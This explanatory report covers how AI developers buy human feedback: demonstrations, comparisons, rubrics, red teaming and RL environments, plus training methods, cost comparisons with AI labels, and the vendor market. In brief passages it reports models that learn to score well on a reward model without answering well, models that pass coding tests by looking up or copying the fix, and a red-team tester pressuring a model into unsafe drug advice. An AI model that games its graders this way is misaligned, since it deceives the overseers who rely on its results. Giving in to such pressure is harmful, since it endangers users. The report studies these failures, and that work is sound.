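# Buying human feedback to align AI models: the market, quality control, provenance and evidence of effect

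## What AI developers buy and how it enters training

Companies that build large language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, pay people to judge, correct and write text for those models to learn from. The field calls this human feedback. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, which gives it knowledge but does not train it to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the training that follows, shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B responds before this later training to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, a treaty on plant breeding and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI trained further, answers in two sentences.

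Human feedback accounts for part of the difference between those two answers. Developers get it from annotators, who may be crowd workers or licensed experts, and often pay a vendor to recruit and manage them. Some of the feedback is for alignment, which means getting a model to be honest, avoid harm and do what people intend, and some is for improving skills such as writing code that runs. Developers collect both kinds in the same formats and use them in the same training methods.

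### One prompt, six products

In an invented prompt, a user writes, "I'm on warfarin and my back is killing me. Can I take ibuprofen?" Warfarin thins the blood and ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding, so a good answer advises against combining them unless a doctor or pharmacist agrees, and mentions what else to ask about.

The simplest thing to buy is a **demonstration**. A pharmacist writes a good answer from scratch, and the developer trains the model to reproduce it, using the same next-word prediction as before but on questions paired with answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method the first ChatGPT followed, used about 10,000 examples at this stage. Lambert reports that within a year or two models wrote ordinary answers better than people did. Tülu 3 learned from about a million examples, most of them machine-written, and much of the human effort has moved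 to writing prompts and to tasks at the limit of models' abilities.

For a **preference comparison**, the model writes two answers and the annotator marks which is better. Here, answer A warns about bleeding and answer B says that a couple of tablets will do no harm. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no option for a tie. Training used only which answer won, and ignored how strongly the annotator preferred it. The winning answer may be wrong, but a comparison between two poor answers can still teach the model something. The format appeals largely because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

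A **rubric** sets out in advance what a good answer contains. For the warfarin question, an expert might write: states that the combination raises the risk of bleeding (5 points); tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist first (4); names an alternative to ask about (2); recommends an ibuprofen dose anyway (minus 2). An answer that meets the first two criteria and then recommends a dose scores 5 + 4 − 2 = 7 out of a possible 11. A grader, usually another model, checks each line, and the total becomes the reward that training tries to raise. The weights here follow a prompt for science questions that Lambert reprints, which asks a language model to draft 7 to 20 criteria worth 1 to 5 points each, with small deductions for common mistakes. Since a model can draft a rubric, a developer who pays an expert for one is paying for a better sense of which omissions matter. A rubric can grade every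 answer the model gives to the question it was written for, whereas a comparison covers only two.

A **written correction** carries more detail than a verdict. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA bought corrections from more than 7,000 annotators through two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. Three to five annotators each wrote 2 to 10 sentences of criticism on an answer, starting with a verdict from a fixed scale that ran from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". NVIDIA kept the three criticisms whose verdicts agreed most closely, and a separate pool of annotators edited the answer to address them. NVIDIA excluded answers that most annotators put at either end of the scale, because they needed either no changes or a complete rewrite.

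The purchased data was used for three kinds of training. Criticisms of 81,642 answers taught one model to criticise, and 14,461 edited answers taught another to revise. A further 3,274 answers were used in comparisons between good and bad edits. In half of the bad edits, the annotator had ignored the criticism and changed whatever seemed to need changing. The other half were unaltered copies of the original, included because the revising model tended to copy. It probably did so because human editors leave most of a text unchanged.

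In an **adversarial test**, also called red teaming, a hired tester tries to make the model fail. Here the tester might claim that a doctor has already approved the ibuprofen, then complain, then plead, until the model recommends a dose. The developer can immediately use the transcript to test the next version. Training on it also requires a better reply. An annotator either writes the reply the model should have given, which enters training as a demonstration, or picks the best of several new attempts, which enters as a comparison.

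The last product, the **reinforcement learning (RL) environment**, lets the model act. For the warfarin case, it might be a mock pharmacy system with patient records, an inbox and a drug-interaction database. A pharmacist writes a task, which consists of a prompt, "deal with this patient's message", and a grader that checks whether the model found the interaction, replied sensibly and left the rest of the record alone. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for Epoch AI's newsletter, define an environment as the actions the model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. Their examples of environments include a code repository with a failing test, a copy of Airbnb and a copy of Excel.

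The model tries each task many times, the grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful strategies more likely. Common methods compare attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 tries. They most wanted graders that a model cannot fool. Developers also use environments as benchmarks and keep successful attempts as demonstrations.

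### From comparisons to a trained model

A rubric or an environment hands training a number. A comparison yields only a winner, and the usual way of turning winners into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of an annotator preferring A to B depends on the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

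Suppose the answer that warns about bleeding has a score of 2 and the careless one has a score of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that annotators will choose the answer with the warning 73% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, and equal scores would give 50%.

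The scores are unknown at the start, so the developer trains a reward model to estimate them. This is a language model with its last layer altered to output a single number, and it is trained on the annotators' comparisons. Its error on each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. If it scores the warning 2 and the careless answer 1, the error is 0.31 when the annotator chose the warning and 1.31 when the annotator chose the careless answer. In either case, training adjusts the scores to make that choice more probable. After tens of thousands of comparisons (InstructGPT's reward model drew on 33,000 prompts), the reward model can score answers that no annotator has read.

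Economists have used the same formula, which they call the binary logit, for decades to study consumer choice. Drawing on that literature, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) cautions that comparisons reveal only the differences between scores, not their absolute level, and only for the kinds of answers that annotators compared. Pooling many annotators also produces one score for all of them, which averages over their disagreements about values.

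Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the original model against the reward model. The model answers a new set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No annotator looks at these answers, which makes the method affordable. This is also its main weakness, because the reward model only approximates people's judgment, and a language model trained against it for long enough will learn to produce answers that score well without being good. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

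Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, does without the separate reward model. For a given reward and penalty on drift, the ideal trained model is exactly the starting model with the probability of each answer scaled up or down according to its reward. Rearranging this equation gives an answer's reward in terms of how far training has raised or lowered its probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in Bradley-Terry, which uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The developer can therefore put probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of rewards and train on the comparisons directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline.

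DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer only relative to the rejected one. In practice it often lowers both, the rejected one further, and Lambert says it is not well understood how this affects what the model writes instead. He also reads published studies as putting DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning, though many leading models have used it because it is much simpler to run. The choice of method changes little for the buyer, since both use the same comparisons between answers.

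### Why comparisons go stale

Rawat's point about coverage matters in practice because the model keeps changing after the annotators finish. Suppose they compared answers from a version that often left out the bleeding risk. The reward model learns to favour answers that mention it. Some months later the model always mentions it, and its answers differ in whether the warning comes first or sits beneath ten lines of caveats. No annotator judged that difference, so the reward model's scores for it are close to guesswork. DPO is affected differently, because it keeps adjusting the probability of sentences that the current model would hardly ever write. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats this mismatch as the main limitation of standard DPO.

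Comparisons of the current model's own answers are called on-policy ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training). People use the term loosely for bought data, to mean answers from the same family of models. In online DPO, which is strictly on-policy, the model writes several answers to each prompt at every step and trains on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers as a pair. A reward model scores the answers, because paid people could not keep up. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that consulting any judge during training, human or machine, can add substantially to the cost. It describes a compromise in which the developer generates one batch of answers from the current model before training begins and mixes the resulting comparisons with older ones. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 rounds.

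How much freshness is worth is less settled than the theory suggests. In favour of it, *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B, a small multilingual model, on pairs of its own answers and then repeated the procedure with another model's answers. With its own answers it improved in 10 of 14 settings. With the borrowed ones it gained at most 1.7 points, and often gained nothing or slipped back. (Borrowing from a different model is a harsher test than reusing an older version of the same one, and these pairs did not come from paid annotators.)

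However, *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that a base Mistral model learned more from pairs written by a much stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, than from its own. Llama and Gemma models already trained to follow instructions learned more from their own pairs. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that on-policy pairs help mainly on tasks with right or wrong answers, such as mathematics, and make little difference in creative writing. The developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, each took preferred answers from a large Qwen model and rejected ones from a tiny one, on the theory that a clear gap in quality matters more than the source of the text.

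These results come from fairly small or open models and rely a good deal on machine judgment, so they apply only loosely to a laboratory buying human comparisons for a frontier model. But that laboratory's model has usually been through instruction training already, and *InCo-DPO* found that borrowed pairs did worse in that condition. Buying comparisons of the current model's responses in rounds therefore looks safer for such a laboratory.

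Demonstrations hardly go out of date, because they are used to train a raw model that has no settled way of answering yet. A rubric or an environment does not depend on old answers, because it grades whatever the current model does. It stops being useful when the model gets too good at the task. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reaches about 70 per cent.

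### Alignment feedback, skill feedback and the invoice

What developers buy has changed a lot in under ten years. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained software agents on Atari games by having people choose between short clips of play. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers applied the method to summaries, question-answering and chat, and crowd workers and contractors made most of the choices. Buyers then began to ask for more detailed feedback. For *HelpSteer* (2023), NVIDIA had about 200 annotators in the United States rate answers for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity as well as overall helpfulness. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), annotators on science and coding tasks needed a relevant degree or experience as a software engineer, and they wrote criticism instead of only giving scores. Rubrics spread in late 2024 and 2025. Environments spread over the same period, after OpenAI's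 o1 had shown what reinforcement learning could do on mathematics and code with checkable answers.

The later products tend to train skills. When a model builds a pivot table in a copy of Excel and a grader compares the result to a reference solution, the feedback concerns only skill. A clear example of alignment-relevant feedback is an annotator preferring a kind but honest reply to a gushing one when a user shares a poem and begs to hear that it is brilliant. The model could already write either reply, and the comparison teaches it which to give.

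Many purchases improve both a model's skills and its alignment. For example, a coding task may require the model to fix a bug so that the tests pass. Barber and Denain heard of models that passed such tasks by looking up the solution or by reading later versions of the code that already contained the fix. An expert who writes a grader to catch this teaches the model both to program and to do what the person asking meant.

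The format of a product does not show whether it serves alignment either. *HelpSteer3* is a large collection of human criticism about how helpful answers are. Wang and colleagues filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and told annotators to skip any that got through, so a model can learn little from the data about refusing dangerous requests. Training on it may well reward honesty, to the extent that annotators checked facts and marked down errors.

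Invoices and revenue figures rarely separate spending on alignment from spending on skill. The prices that Barber and Denain collected vary with task complexity, environment fidelity and exclusivity, but none of them distinguishes between the two purposes. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in a year, but nobody could tell from that sum alone how much of it, if any, would go on making models more honest. A buyer can find out by reading the prompts, rubrics and graders it has paid for, but an outsider who knows only a vendor's revenue can't.

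## Deciding which judgments to pay people for

A model can do much of the work that annotators do, such as comparing two answers, grading one against a rubric or criticising a draft. Lambert puts the price of a model's judgment in 2026 at less than a cent, compared with a dollar or more for a preference comparison from a person. A developer should therefore pay a person only when the human judgment adds enough value over the model's to justify the extra cost.

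For a preference comparison, most of the extra value comes from avoiding wrong labels, a label being the record of which answer won. Let e_m be the chance that the model picks the wrong answer and e_h the chance that the person does. Let L be what one wrong label costs the developer through its effect on the trained model, and let c_h and c_m be the prices of the human and the machine label. Paying the person makes sense when

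(e_m − e_h) × L > c_h − c_m

Suppose a person charges $5 to judge an answer about warfarin and a model costs 1 cent, a difference of $4.99. If the model is wrong 10% of the time and the person 2%, the person is worth paying when a wrong label does more than about $62 of damage. If both are wrong equally often, no amount of damage justifies the extra cost.

Of these quantities, a developer usually knows only the prices. L is especially hard to estimate because it depends on how much label errors harm the trained model. The meaning of "wrong" also varies with the question. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) calls an AI judge biased wherever its probability of preferring answer A differs from people's. This definition suits a question such as how gently to phrase bad news, where the developer wants to learn people's preferences. It suits questions about drug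 interactions less well, because a model that corrected an annotator's mistake would also count as biased.

### How a model takes the annotator's place

The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022 and still uses for its Claude models. The constitution is a list of written principles, and the method uses it twice.

First, the model answers a prompt. The developer picks a principle, such as whether the answer is truthful or whether it encourages violence, and has the model criticise its answer on that point and rewrite it. The developer repeats this with other principles, then trains the model on the prompt and the last rewrite, as it would on a pharmacist's demonstration. If the first answer to the warfarin question had said that a couple of tablets would do no harm, a principle about truthfulness might lead the model to add the bleeding risk.

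Next, a model compares two answers to a prompt, labelled A and B, and chooses the one that better fits one or more given principles. Early versions checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the letter A or the letter B. Judge models now more commonly write out their reasoning before choosing. The choices are used to train a reward model, and the rest of the process is ordinary RLHF.

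Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the general name for training in which a model supplies the judgments. A constitution is optional, since the developer can give an off-the-shelf model the instructions it would have given annotators and ask which answer is better.

Anthropic's original version used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for the rest, so its reward model learned from both. Anthropic did not test AI labels alone in that work, or compare them directly with human labels.

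Constitutional AI also moves some human work from labelling to drafting. Rawat points out that the trained model's preferences then come from the developer's principles and the judging model's own training, rather than from a sample of people. Anthropic has experimented with letting outside groups write the principles. A few weeks of careful work on a constitution may affect more of the model's behaviour than thousands of individual labels, but a mistake in the constitution will affect every label that depends on it.

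### Human and machine labels compared

The first large direct comparison favoured machine labels over human ones. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) took public collections of human comparisons for three tasks (summarising Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation) and relabelled the same pairs of answers with PaLM 2 Large, then one of Google's leading models. The order of the answers in the prompt tended to affect the model's choice, so they had it judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the machine labels, and used each to train a small version of PaLM 2.

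Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those from a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human labels. For helpful conversation, the rates were 63% and 64%. Neither gap was statistically significant, and evaluators had no clear preference when they compared the two trained models directly. They judged 88% of the answers from the model trained on AI labels to be harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline. Human labels may have done worse here because many pairs of answers were about equally safe, which would make people's choices between them close to random.

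The human labels on these tasks cost more than ten times as much, so they fail the test above. But they came from ordinary annotators making fairly easy choices, so the result has little bearing on what a pharmacist would add. On a fourth dataset, the Stanford Human Preferences collection, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after Lee and colleagues corrected for answer length, so equal results on a task can mean that both kinds of feedback failed.

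*HRLAIF* (2024) found that simple AI labelling was much less accurate on problems with a correct solution than on open questions, based on human checks of 500 sampled pairs in each main category of prompt. A multi-stage labelling procedure for multiple-choice and mathematics questions recovered much of the lost accuracy. GPT-4 was right about 88% of the time when judging whether answers were harmful.

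More recent evidence makes a stronger case for people, under particular conditions. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million public comparisons and tested ways of filtering them. They started with a reward model trained on a small, trusted set, added comparisons filtered in different ways, and scored the resulting models on benchmarks that check whether they pick the better answer. Filtering by a group of language models raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples before they judged improved their filtering by 0.9 points.

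A second experiment shows where the human advantage came from by having the same annotators work under three conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their work raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when they also had a language model's notes on what a good answer to that prompt would contain, and 74.2 when they followed the full procedure. The full procedure required them to check facts with a search engine and, for code, to have a language model run it and check that it worked. They could consult other models freely but had to make the final decision themselves.

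The annotators labelled a different subset of the data in each condition, and the choice of subset alone changed scores by up to 0.6 points. The gain from unaided judgment was only 0.4 points, so it may come from the difference in subsets. If so, a person who just reads two answers and picks one adds little, which is roughly what Lee and colleagues found using a different method. A person who looks things up adds a good deal more but takes longer, and a buyer who pays the lower price for unaided judgments won't get that larger gain.

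This evidence is also limited because Liu and colleagues ran these comparisons for only the first of eight rounds of cleaning, as repeating the whole process was impractical. They acknowledge that their machine judges may have been too weak. The benchmarks test only the reward model, and a better reward model does not guarantee a better chatbot. Judging models have improved since mid-2025, so the gap may have narrowed on questions that a model with a search tool can settle.

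#### Noise and bias

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while machine preference data has low noise and high bias. In 1,000 comparisons between an accurate answer A and a longer but wrong answer B, about 700 labels will favour A if annotators choose correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting reward model scores A higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so training pushes the model towards accuracy despite about 300 wrong labels. More labels make that estimate more precise.

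Now suppose an AI judge is right on 95% of all comparisons but always prefers the longer answer in cases like this one. All 1,000 labels favour B. The reward model learns to reward the error, and buying more of the same labels only strengthens it. The AI judge has the better overall accuracy and does more damage on this kind of question. (People also share some systematic errors, including a liking for length, so their bias is lower only by comparison.)

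Lambert cites work showing that language models are inconsistent judges and favor their own answers over those of other models. He still thinks that most developers don't need to train a special judge, because the leading models already get extensive training in judging. He makes an exception for tasks that depend on private information missing from the public internet. Those tasks are also a reason to pay people. For example, a hospital's pharmacists know which warnings their patients misread, and a general-purpose model has probably never seen that information.

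### Sending the doubtful cases to people

The model's chance of error varies between comparisons, so a developer can apply the rule to each one. In routing, the model labels most of the data and people label the items it is likely to get wrong. Those items are hard to identify before anyone has checked them.

In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda and colleagues started with comparisons that had both a human and a machine label. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform under any given division of the labelling between humans and machines, then chose the division with the best prediction. The resulting mixture beat both all-human and all-machine labels on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. This is evidence of better quality more than of savings, because the method needs both labels on a sizeable set before it can decide which comparisons should go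 to humans. RewardBench has also become a weaker guide to the quality of reward models. Liu and colleagues found that among 31 leading open reward models, raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not consistently improve results on newer tests.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report that reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback matched the quality of a fully human-labelled dataset with 6% to 7% of the human labels.

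1. A general-purpose language model labels every comparison.
2. A reward model trains on those labels, then scores both answers in each pair.
3. The developer ranks the pairs by how far the score of the chosen answer exceeds that of the rejected one. A large positive gap means the label fits the patterns in the rest of the data. A small or negative gap suggests a hard case or a mistake.
4. The developer reverses the most strongly contradicted labels automatically and sends the next most doubtful to people.
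5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times to give it more weight, together with the machine labels that look safe. The process then repeats.

Repeating the human labels and leaving out doubtful machine ones in the last step turned out to be essential. When Xu and colleagues did neither, five rounds of human labelling barely raised accuracy above its starting level of about 75%. With both, accuracy reached 87.7% on one dataset and 83.7% on the other.

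#### What the 6% figure measures

The main tests used two public datasets, Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers (HH-RLHF) and OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries (TL;DR). With GPT-4o as the first labeller, accuracy on unseen comparisons rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF with 6% human labels, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR with 7%.

However, Xu and colleagues hired no annotators for these experiments. When the method required a human label, they took it from the existing dataset, whose labels they had already altered. They considered the original labels too noisy, so they trained a reward model on all of them and reversed every label that contradicted the model's prediction, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They treated the altered labels as the correct answers throughout.

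This weakens the claim in two ways. The altered labels are ones that a reward model has already been able to learn, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. More seriously, each "human" label bought under the method had been cleaned using information from all the others. A developer who buys only 6% of the labels doesn't have the full set needed to clean them.

The table shows the results of training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with DPO on each set of labels. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the trained model's answer over that of a version without preference training.

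| Labels used in training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels chosen at random | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels chosen by RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| All human, as originally given | 51.0 | 59.4 |
| All human, after the reversals | 55.7 | 60.2 |

The second and third rows can be compared fairly because both drew on the same altered labels, and the comparison supports aiming human effort at doubtful cases rather than spreading it at random. With 4,000 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the 5.6-point difference on HH-RLHF is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. Comparing the third and fourth rows is less informative because the targeted labels had been cleaned and the original labels had not.

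On TL;DR, GPT-4o's labels did about as well as the original human labels, scoring 59.2 against 59.4. A developer could have avoided paying for any human labels on this dataset with almost no loss in score, which agrees with the earlier finding on Reddit summaries.

Xu and colleagues argue that annotators would make fewer mistakes if they had fewer items to label. That is plausible, but the method gives them the hard items, on which people tend to be slower and less reliable. Until someone runs the method with newly hired annotators, the 6% figure is better read as what is possible with unusually clean labels.

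Routing is also bad at catching consistent mistakes. It finds labels that contradict the general pattern, which works well only for scattered mistakes. If the AI judge always picks longer answers, the reward model learns to favor them too, and the affected pairs look safe. RLTHF checks some of the pairs that look safest, but the check covers less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 comparisons for HH-RLHF. That is enough to reveal a judge that is applying the wrong criteria throughout, but probably too few to reveal a bias confined to one kind of question.

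### A budget for 100,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer wants 100,000 comparisons, and a human label costs $5 and a machine label 1 cent. Buying every label from people costs $500,000. If people label 7,000 (7%) for $35,000 and a model labels the other 93,000 for $930, the total is $35,930, which saves $464,070, or about 93%. RLTHF has the model label everything first, which adds $70.

The saving disappears if the model's labels are bad enough. Let the excess error rate be the share of the 93,000 machine labels that are wrong, minus the share that people would have got wrong on the same items. The developer breaks even when

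93,000 × excess error rate × L = $464,070

so the excess error rate multiplied by L comes to $4.99, the difference in price between the two labels.

| Cost to the developer of one wrong label | Excess error rate that cancels the saving |
|---|---|
| $5 | 99.8% |
| $20 | 25% |
| $50 | 10% |
| $100 | 5% |
| $500 | 1% |

If a wrong label does no more damage than the price of replacing it, machine labels are the better buy at almost any error rate. But if the comparisons concern medical advice and each wrong label does $500 of damage, one extra error per hundred labels is enough to cancel the saving. This suggests dividing the budget by subject as well as by the model's uncertainty, and paying people to judge a larger share of the medical questions even where that uncertainty seems low.

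The table also assumes that each wrong label does the same damage, regardless of the others. If the errors all train the model toward the same bad behavior, the first few hundred may do most of the harm, and an average over 93,000 labels is a poor measure of that harm.

The saving also depends on the price of the human labels. If the doubtful items need a specialist at $50 per label, the 7,000 human labels cost $350,000 and the whole plan costs $350,930, so the saving over labelling everything at $5 shrinks to $149,070. The specialist's labels may well be worth more, but the 93% saving no longer applies.

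A developer needs an estimate of the model's error rate before using any of this. The items routed to people can't provide one because they are the hardest, so the developer also has to pay people to label a random sample of the items the model labelled. A sample of 1,000 costs another $5,000. If people disagree with the model on 20% of the sample, the true rate of disagreement is probably within 2.5 percentage points of that. Some disagreements will be the annotators' mistakes, so a second person should check them. The total is still only about $41,000.

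If the sample shows that the machine labels are unusable and the developer cannot tell which ones are wrong, the developer has to pay people to redo all 93,000. The total, including the sample, is then $505,930, slightly more than buying human labels from the start. A pilot on a few thousand comparisons would avoid most of that risk.

Lambert advises trying AI feedback first and expecting to add human feedback as the operation grows. He notes that no study has found the best balance between the two across a wide range of subjects. NVIDIA's published training methods combine human comparisons from Scale AI with machine feedback.

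### Judgments that no single developer will buy

So far L has included only losses to the developer that pays for the label, but some feedback is worth more to all developers together than to any one buyer. Suppose a safety dataset costs $100,000 and would be worth $60,000 to each of two developers. Neither will buy it alone, because it would lose $40,000. If they split the price equally, each would be $10,000 better off. But each may prefer to wait, because it would gain the full $60,000 if the other paid and it got the dataset free.

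This is the usual argument about public goods, except that a dataset's owner can keep it secret. One developer's use of the dataset still leaves just as much for the next. A vendor could therefore make the dataset at its own expense and sell it to both developers for $55,000 each, which would cover the cost and leave everyone slightly better off. This wouldn't work if buyers insisted on exclusive rights, and Barber and Denain found developers paying extra for exclusivity in RL environments.

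A vendor also cannot charge people who benefit from a dataset without buying it. When a model refuses to help someone contaminate a water supply, the people who drink the water benefit, and most of them are not the developer's customers. If the dataset cost $150,000 and was worth $60,000 to each of the two developers, they would not buy it even by splitting the cost. It would still be worth making if it spared other people more than $30,000 of harm.

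Developers gain privately from safe products, because customers leave a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, and regulators and courts can impose costs. The $60,000 should already include those gains, so anyone who raises them as an objection is in effect arguing that $60,000 is too low. If the dataset were worth $110,000 to one developer, that developer would buy it. The objection seems right for common and embarrassing failures. Anthropic, for example, collected its own harmlessness comparisons and then developed Constitutional AI to produce more, without waiting for anyone to share the cost. The objection is weaker for harms that are rare, fall mainly on third parties or are hard to trace to a particular model. It is also weaker for tests that would let the public compare developers, since a company that expects to come second has little reason to fund one.

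#### Attempts to fill the gap

Some developers have released feedback data for free. Anthropic released HH-RLHF, with about 161,000 training comparisons, and OpenAI released the human preferences behind TL;DR, with about 93,000. Much of the research in this section depends on these two datasets. In 2023, the OpenAssistant project published conversations that volunteers had written and ranked. By 2025, Liu and colleagues could draw on more than 40 public sources whose licences allowed it.

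However, when Liu and colleagues trained on another 12 million of these comparisons without cleaning them, the reward model did no better than one trained on the small starting set. Language models had labelled much of the public data. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 used the same base model or very similar training data, which Liu and colleagues read as a sign that open preference data had stagnated since September 2024. Carefully checked human judgments appear to be scarcer than unchecked comparisons, and they are also more expensive.

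This does not prove that developers buy too little human data. Lambert reports that companies often regard it as a major advantage over competitors, so they may buy plenty and keep it private. In that case, the loss comes from several companies paying for similar safety data and from outside researchers having to work with old labels. For example, *RLTHF*, a 2025 paper, had to reverse a fifth or more of the labels in its public datasets before using them.

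Other proposals would share the cost more deliberately. *The Future of Open Human Feedback* (Don-Yehiya et al., 2024) argued for a commons in which users of many models contribute feedback that anyone can train on. Its running costs would include filtering spam and handling consent, which volunteers are less keen to do than rate answers. MLCommons, an industry consortium, commissioned prompts for its AILuminate safety benchmark, released in December 2024, and kept some hidden so that developers could not train on them. A consortium is well suited to buying these prompts because every member needs the test and none would trust a rival to write it.

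Governments also fund some of the work. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million from public, private and charitable backers. Such grants mostly support research and may not pay for any labels unless applicants ask for them.

Comparisons become outdated, so a public funder with $100,000 would probably do more good by paying experts to write and check prompts, rubrics and hidden tests than by buying another 20,000 comparisons at $5 each.

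## Who sells human feedback and who buys it

A developer that wants human feedback can hire people itself or go to a vendor. If it wants 500 rubrics for questions about drug interactions, one vendor will find it pharmacists to write them, another will deliver the finished rubrics, and a third may already sell a set of medical rubrics. The more of the work the developer hands over, the less it learns about who wrote the rubrics and how.

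### What the vendors sell

Expert marketplaces sell access to people. Mercor began in 2023 by matching engineers in India with American start-ups, using software that screens CVs, conducts video interviews and handles contracts. AI developers needed the same engineers to write and grade coding tasks, and Mercor later added doctors, lawyers and other professionals. Handshake began as a recruitment site for students and has 18 million students and alumni in its network, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors. Turing, which used to place software engineers, and micro1 offer a similar service.

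Marketplace customers can buy recruitment alone. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a Chinese profile of the company, reports that Mercor offers to let customers keep control of their data, use their own platform and deal directly with the experts. Mercor also runs whole projects, in which writers draft tasks and grading criteria and reviewers approve them or send them back. The size of a marketplace's network is a poor guide to how many people are available. Mercor claims nearly five million experts, but in May 2026 it had just over 30,000 active contractors a week.

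Managed annotation firms sell completed work. The developer supplies prompts and instructions, and the firm recruits, screens and supervises the annotators. Surge AI, one such firm, engages more than a million gig workers through a subsidiary called Data Annotation. Scale AI, an older rival, built separate platforms for labelling images and for judging language models. Surge charges 1.5 to 10 times as much as its competitors, according to Contrary Research, and pitches to data scientists, hoping they will recognise better data and pay for it.

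Snorkel AI sells finished datasets and RL environments. It spun out of a Stanford laboratory in 2019 as a software company and launched its data business in September 2025. Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* (2026) reports that experts design the scenarios, tasks and rubrics, while AI models do much of the quality checking. Customers pay for the data rather than for the experts' time.

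Many smaller firms sell only environments. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 of them, most with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. The larger vendors have moved into the same business. Surge now markets environments as its main product, and Mercor bought an environment start-up, Deeptune, in July 2026.

Research panels supply feedback from members of the public. Prolific, which became known for recruiting participants for academic studies, also sells to AI developers. A panel suits questions that experts judge poorly. For example, pharmacists can say whether a warning about warfarin is correct, but patients can better judge whether they understand it.

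Arena gets similar judgments without paying for them. It gives the public free access to models on its website, including unreleased ones, and asks visitors which answers they prefer. About five million people a month take part, and Arena sells the resulting rankings and analysis to the developers whose models it ranks (Asplund, *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*). Visitors choose whether to take part, so their preferences may differ from those of a panel a researcher selected by age or country.

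#### Hiring in-house

Developers also employ annotators directly. xAI has hired "AI tutors" since it started, and OpenAI is building its own human data team. Cohere, an early customer of Surge, moved its annotation in-house in 2023. Barber and Denain heard three reasons for this: saving the vendor's margin, keeping training plans secret, and using expertise the developer already has, for instance in AI research. But one founder told them that the main attraction of the big vendors is that "they have the guys" and can staff a project faster than the developer could.

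How much a developer can save by recruiting and managing contractors itself depends on how much it spends. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, and the rest covers recruitment, management and profit. On those terms, a developer that spends $100 million a year pays about $33 million on top of the contractors' pay, which would fund a substantial in-house team. With a budget of $1 million, that share is only about $330,000, and the developer would struggle to hire, vet and supervise specialists in several fields for that amount.

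### Revenue and valuations

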